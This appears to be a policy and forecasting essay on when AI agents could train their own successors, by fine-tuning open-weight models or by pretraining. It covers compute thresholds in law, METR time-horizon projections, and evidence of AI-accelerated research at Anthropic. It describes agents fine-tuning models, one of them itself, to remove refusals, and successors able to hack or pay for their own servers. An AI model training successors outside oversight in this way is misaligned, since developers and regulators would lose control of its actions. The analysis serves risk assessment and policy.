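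A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor customers, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer loses all these options once the weights are public. After that, only the owners of the machines can control how the model is used. A company can refuse to deploy an untested model, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer. For a successor that a company trains and uses itself, these controls are probably more useful than another attempt at refusal training.

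### Why compute thresholds miss these models

Laws mostly identify powerful models by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

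The LoRA job on Kimi K2 from earlier, with 100 million tokens, takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Threshold | FLOP | Times larger than the LoRA job |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 7,700 |
| EU, a third of Kimi K2's pretraining | 10²⁴ | 77,000 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 770,000 |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 7.7 million |

To pass the Commission's one-third line, an agent would have to fine-tune Kimi K2 on nearly 8 trillion tokens, half as many as Moonshot used to train it. If the original compute is unknown and can't be estimated, the Commission uses a third of its own thresholds instead. The lower of these is almost eight times the total compute budget of an InnovationEval agent.

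California's law does add fine-tuning to the compute of the original model, but its duties apply only to developers who have themselves used 10²⁶ FLOP or intend to, so they don't cover a person who fine-tunes someone else's model. The original models may also fall below that threshold. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion tokens of pretraining to reach it, ten times what Kimi K2 had. Kimi K3 quite likely passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold, which would take about 16 trillion tokens. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing closed frontier models for hacking risk did not cover open ones at the time.

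There is still a good case for keeping the compute thresholds. A developer can calculate a run's compute before starting it, but can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists. The fine-tunes worth worrying about also inherit their abilities from a checkpoint that took an enormous run to produce, and a threshold can cover that run. Its developer has the money and staff to test what the model could do with its refusals removed, and can still decide not to publish the weights.

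Lowering the one-third rule far enough to cover a LoRA job would put legal duties on thousands of people making harmless changes, such as training Inkling to tell dad jokes. A better addition would be a duty to test a modified model before giving it powerful tools, however little compute the modification took. Companies that deploy agents could comply, but the duty would not stop an anonymous user with a rented server. In that case, the last decision that could have made a difference was the original developer's choice to release the weights.

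## When could agents train such successors?

Agents can already produce a capable successor by fine-tuning a strong open-weight model. They will probably be able to pretrain one under a single person's direction in 2027. A simple projection suggests they could pretrain a leading model without human direction in early 2028, but most of the projection's weak points bias it toward an early date, so 2029 or later looks more likely.

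### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

How soon agents could train successors this way depends mainly on the companies that release weights. The agent's part costs a few hundred dollars, and Inkling ran such a job on itself in July 2026. Open-weight models trail the best public closed models by three to ten months. If that lag holds, weights as capable as the leading public models of December 2026 will be free to download between March and October 2027.

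If the standard is hacking ability, agents could train such a successor now. GLM-5.3 has already built working attacks on Firefox, so fine-tuning would not need to add that ability. A successor that could pay for its own servers, or train an equally strong model without being told how, may have to wait for another release or two.

The lag could also grow, because releasing weights is a business decision. If Moonshot and its rivals stopped releasing them, agents would be limited to the checkpoints already available and the improvements they could make by post-training, which are currently small.

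### Pretraining with one person in charge

Mirendil-Base showed that one researcher with agents can pretrain a model of at least 100 billion parameters. It is not yet a full successor, because Mirendil had only begun the post-training that would let it act as an agent. Flint, which a small team of people and agents built from scratch, already works as a coding agent but has only 40 billion parameters. Nobody has yet published a working coding agent of Mirendil-Base's size that one researcher built with agents.

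Agents will probably train such successors in 2027. Mirendil has raised $1.2 billion and was already training two larger models in October. The hardest remaining step may be reinforcement learning, which needs fast software for generating text. OpenAI's agents failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks of that kind. Successors trained this way would lack proper safety training only if the person in charge left it out or did it badly.

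### A projection for agents working alone

The best available measure of how long an agent can work unaided is the time horizon. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time.

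Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Mirendil-Base took three and a half months, which is about 600 working hours for one person. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(600 / 27) ≈ 4.5

At 3.6 months each, they take 16 months, so by about March 2028 an agent would complete a project of that length half the time.

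The 600 hours is the weakest number in this calculation. It is how long the project took a researcher who had agents to do most of the work, whereas METR times its tasks by how long they take people. A model of this size normally takes dozens of people. If 30 people would have needed the same three and a half months, the project is 18,000 hours long, and the date moves to September 2029. That estimate is probably too long, because a group of agents can divide the work as a human team does, and agents already do most of it. They can't yet replace the researcher's 600 hours of choosing ideas and judging results, so the right length is somewhere between 600 and 18,000 hours.

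Half of all attempts would still fail. That is tolerable when an experiment costs a few dollars, but at $10 million an attempt, one success would cost $20 million on average, assuming that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. In METR's early results, the tasks that a model completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those it completed 50% of the time. Waiting for 80% reliability would therefore add about eight months.

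### Tasks with checkable answers

METR's 27-hour time horizon applies to tasks that a program can score, but a program can't score much of the work of directing a training run. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as when a researcher picks a direction.

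Even in programming, work that passes a test can still fall short of what users need. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' contributions that passed a standard benchmark's automated tests.

Records of ordinary research work suggest much shorter time horizons. By November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. This implies a time horizon of about three hours, a ninth of METR's figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal data with the time horizons that METR's trend would predict for the same models. At 80% success, the predictions are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap would take five doublings, or another year and a half.

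Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the trend. If that continues, adding a fixed delay will give dates that are too early, because the gap will keep widening. But four months is a short period, and people may give their agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam's critics also object that some of the tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be well ahead of both companies.

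### If the trend bends

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons are less certain. They could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the estimates of human time are off by as much as individual people's times differ, which would move the projected date by about four months either way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

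*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put the trend's growth at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been able to increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their spending, but once it takes a sizable share, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget. In November, METR reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still ten times a year, so the predicted slowdown had not shown up by then.

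Progress could also speed up if agents improve the research that produces the next agents. The table includes a mild version of this speedup, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table's slow column uses METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months.

| Starting point and length of project | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
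|---|---|---|---|
| 27-hour time horizon, 600-hour project | June 2029 | March 2028 | January 2028 |
| 3-hour time horizon, 600-hour project | May 2031 | March 2029 | July 2028 |
| 27-hour time horizon, 18,000-hour project | May 2032 | September 2029 | October 2028 |

Early 2028 is close to the earliest date in the table, and most of the others fall between mid-2028 and 2031. METR tested public models, and the laboratories' unreleased models may be some months ahead, which would make every date a little earlier.

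All these dates are for a project like Mirendil-Base, which was not a leading model even on the code test where it did well. A leading model takes more people and far more money, and the standard will have risen by the time agents can meet today's. Someone would also have to give the agents the chips. So 2029 is a reasonable guess for when agents could pretrain a large model alone, succeeding about half the time, but it is probably a little early for a leading model.

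### What today's leading capability will cost

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, as researchers find better designs, data and training methods. At some point an agent with a modest budget could therefore pretrain a model as good as the leading ones of December 2026. If the price falls by a factor *f* each year, the wait is

years = log(cost today / budget) / log *f*

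Both numbers on the right are uncertain. Grok 4's training run cost about $490 million, so $500 million is a reasonable starting figure for a leading model, though the latest ones could have cost several times more or less. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had been falling about threefold a year. Estimates based on benchmark scores run as high as 16 to 26 times a year, but those are probably too high because later models have had more reasoning training and more practice on tasks that resemble the benchmarks.

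| Price falls each year by a factor of | $10 million is enough | $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | mid-2030 | late 2036 |
| 10 | August 2028 | August 2031 |
| 20 | March 2028 | mid-2030 |

If the starting cost were three times higher, these dates would be a year later in the top row and about six months later in the middle row. Cheaper chips would make them earlier. The table also assumes that whoever has the budget knows the best current methods, but leading developers keep theirs secret. The middle row is therefore probably optimistic for an agent outside those companies. In that row, $10 million becomes enough around 2029 and $10,000 in the early to mid-2030s.

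An agent with $10,000 has little reason to wait that long. If developers keep releasing weights, in 2027 it will be able to download a model that matches today's leading models and spend the money on fine-tuning. The price of pretraining matters mainly if those releases stop, or if somebody wants a model with no earlier developer's training in it.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI recently published data that could mean prices are falling faster. The company measured how well 13 of its base models predict code from its own codebase. It used log-perplexity, which resembles autoresearch's bits per byte but averages over tokens instead of bytes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen seven times faster since February 2026, by about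 0.156 a year. With natural logarithms, the typical probability the models give to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

This does not mean that training costs have fallen seven times faster, because a lower loss can come from better methods or from a bigger run, and we can't tell the two apart from the loss alone. The earlier pace was also unusually slow, so any recovery would look steep by comparison. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training.

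The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the recovery has an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. By then the company had far more chips than its last successful run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. On this account, people did most of the research, and the rapid improvement will end once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

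The measurement may also be flawed. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the result is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for that.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible reason METR suggested in December. Models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. Log-perplexity measures the prediction of one token at a time, so it doesn't capture this difference. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less than its usual research.

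Models with similar pretraining loss can differ considerably in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two older models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

The loss data is therefore a reason to take the table's faster rows more seriously, but it doesn't establish a rate. The strongest reason to expect further falls is a forecast by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

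### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

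The main public measurement is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

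*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company made them to keep confidential information from helping other developers, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's conclusion should count for more than the public graph alone would justify, because METR saw the redacted evidence. But readers have to trust its judgment on the most important point, how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

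Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had passed that point, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

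Anthropic's speed-up could instead be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or so later than at OpenAI. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong page still in use, nostalgebraist argues that this was really a change at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models went through a similar one in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up once, by about the same factor. METR's finding that AI is now the main cause contradicts this explanation, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for that finding.

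If METR is right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works it out in steps. Capability grows through better methods and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate *c*, and methods used to improve at rate *s*, then doubling the total requires methods to improve at

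2(*s* + *c*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*

That is 2.5 to 3 times the old rate if *c* is between *s*/2 and *s*. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. New methods depend on both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

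A tenfold gain seems hard to reconcile with InnovationEval, where agents with plenty of compute failed to invent a useful method. The two results fit together more easily if people still supply the ideas and agents have made everything else much faster, as happened at Mirendil. METR's finding would then be strong evidence for rapid progress and for training that one person directs, but weaker evidence that agents could soon train models without that person.

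### The forecasts

OpenAI's target date for a fully fledged automated researcher is March 2028. Because the date is a target, it reflects what OpenAI is trying to do as well as what it expects.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, expects more capable agents, and sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point when a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

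METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and in August even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance by November. They then tried several methods:

- Extending the recent rate at which AI's research judgment improves gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
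- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028.
- Their full model, limited to the runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

The methods agree fairly well, but they all rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution there, most of the dates are too early. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who also extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data. His projection, which uses largely the same evidence, has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

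In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. The forecast changed mainly because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. That argument is stronger for the parts of training research where results can be checked, as in mathematics, than for deciding what to train.

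Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

| Forecast | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, automated researcher | target of March 2028 | AI research by agents, including training |
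| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | AI research by agents, including training |
| Todd, nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | plausibly by the end of 2027 | AI research by agents, including training |
| Patel, AI matches the best AI researchers | about 2028 | AI research by agents, including training |
| METR's simple model of February 2026, 99% automation of AI research | about 2032 | AI research by agents, including training |
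| Lifland and colleagues, AI better than top experts at almost everything | 35–65% before 2028 | AI progress in general |
| Patel, AI matches the best experts in every field | by 2030 | AI progress in general |
| Erdil, AI better than any human expert | 20% before 2029 | AI progress in general |
| Erdil, full automation | median of 2040 | AI progress in general |

Erdil's date of 2040 and OpenAI's date of 2028 don't directly contradict each other, because agents could take over model training long before AI can do every other job. Erdil's 20% figure is more relevant, because an intelligence explosion would require AI to do most of the research.

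### How good past forecasts were

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, would be 32% at the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.

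Based on that record, OpenAI's date of March 2028 is probably a little early, and METR's date of 2032, which comes from a model built before most of this year's progress, is probably too late. But the record covers forecasts of things like revenue and benchmark scores. None of the forecasts about automating AI research has reached its date yet, and AI progress can exceed every prediction about checkable tests while falling short on judgment.

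A forecast by Ajeya Cotra shows how hard it is to revise these dates well. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in March Cotra called the prediction much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's figure in November was 27 hours, so the original forecast now looks about right. METR had moved to harder tasks in the meantime, so the comparison is rough, and the rise from 12 hours to 27 in nine months isn't good evidence that the doubling time has lengthened. Still, forecasters who have just been surprised can overcorrect, and most of the forecasts for 2027 date from the weeks after METR's assessment.

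None of these forecasts gives a date when a company would let agents commit hundreds of millions of dollars of compute by themselves. Several developers want to slow that step. As Kaplan explains, Pachocki has proposed that laboratories agree on limits for pretraining loss and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such limits would delay the pretraining of a leading model, whether people or agents directed it, but would not restrict fine-tuning, which does not change the base model's loss.
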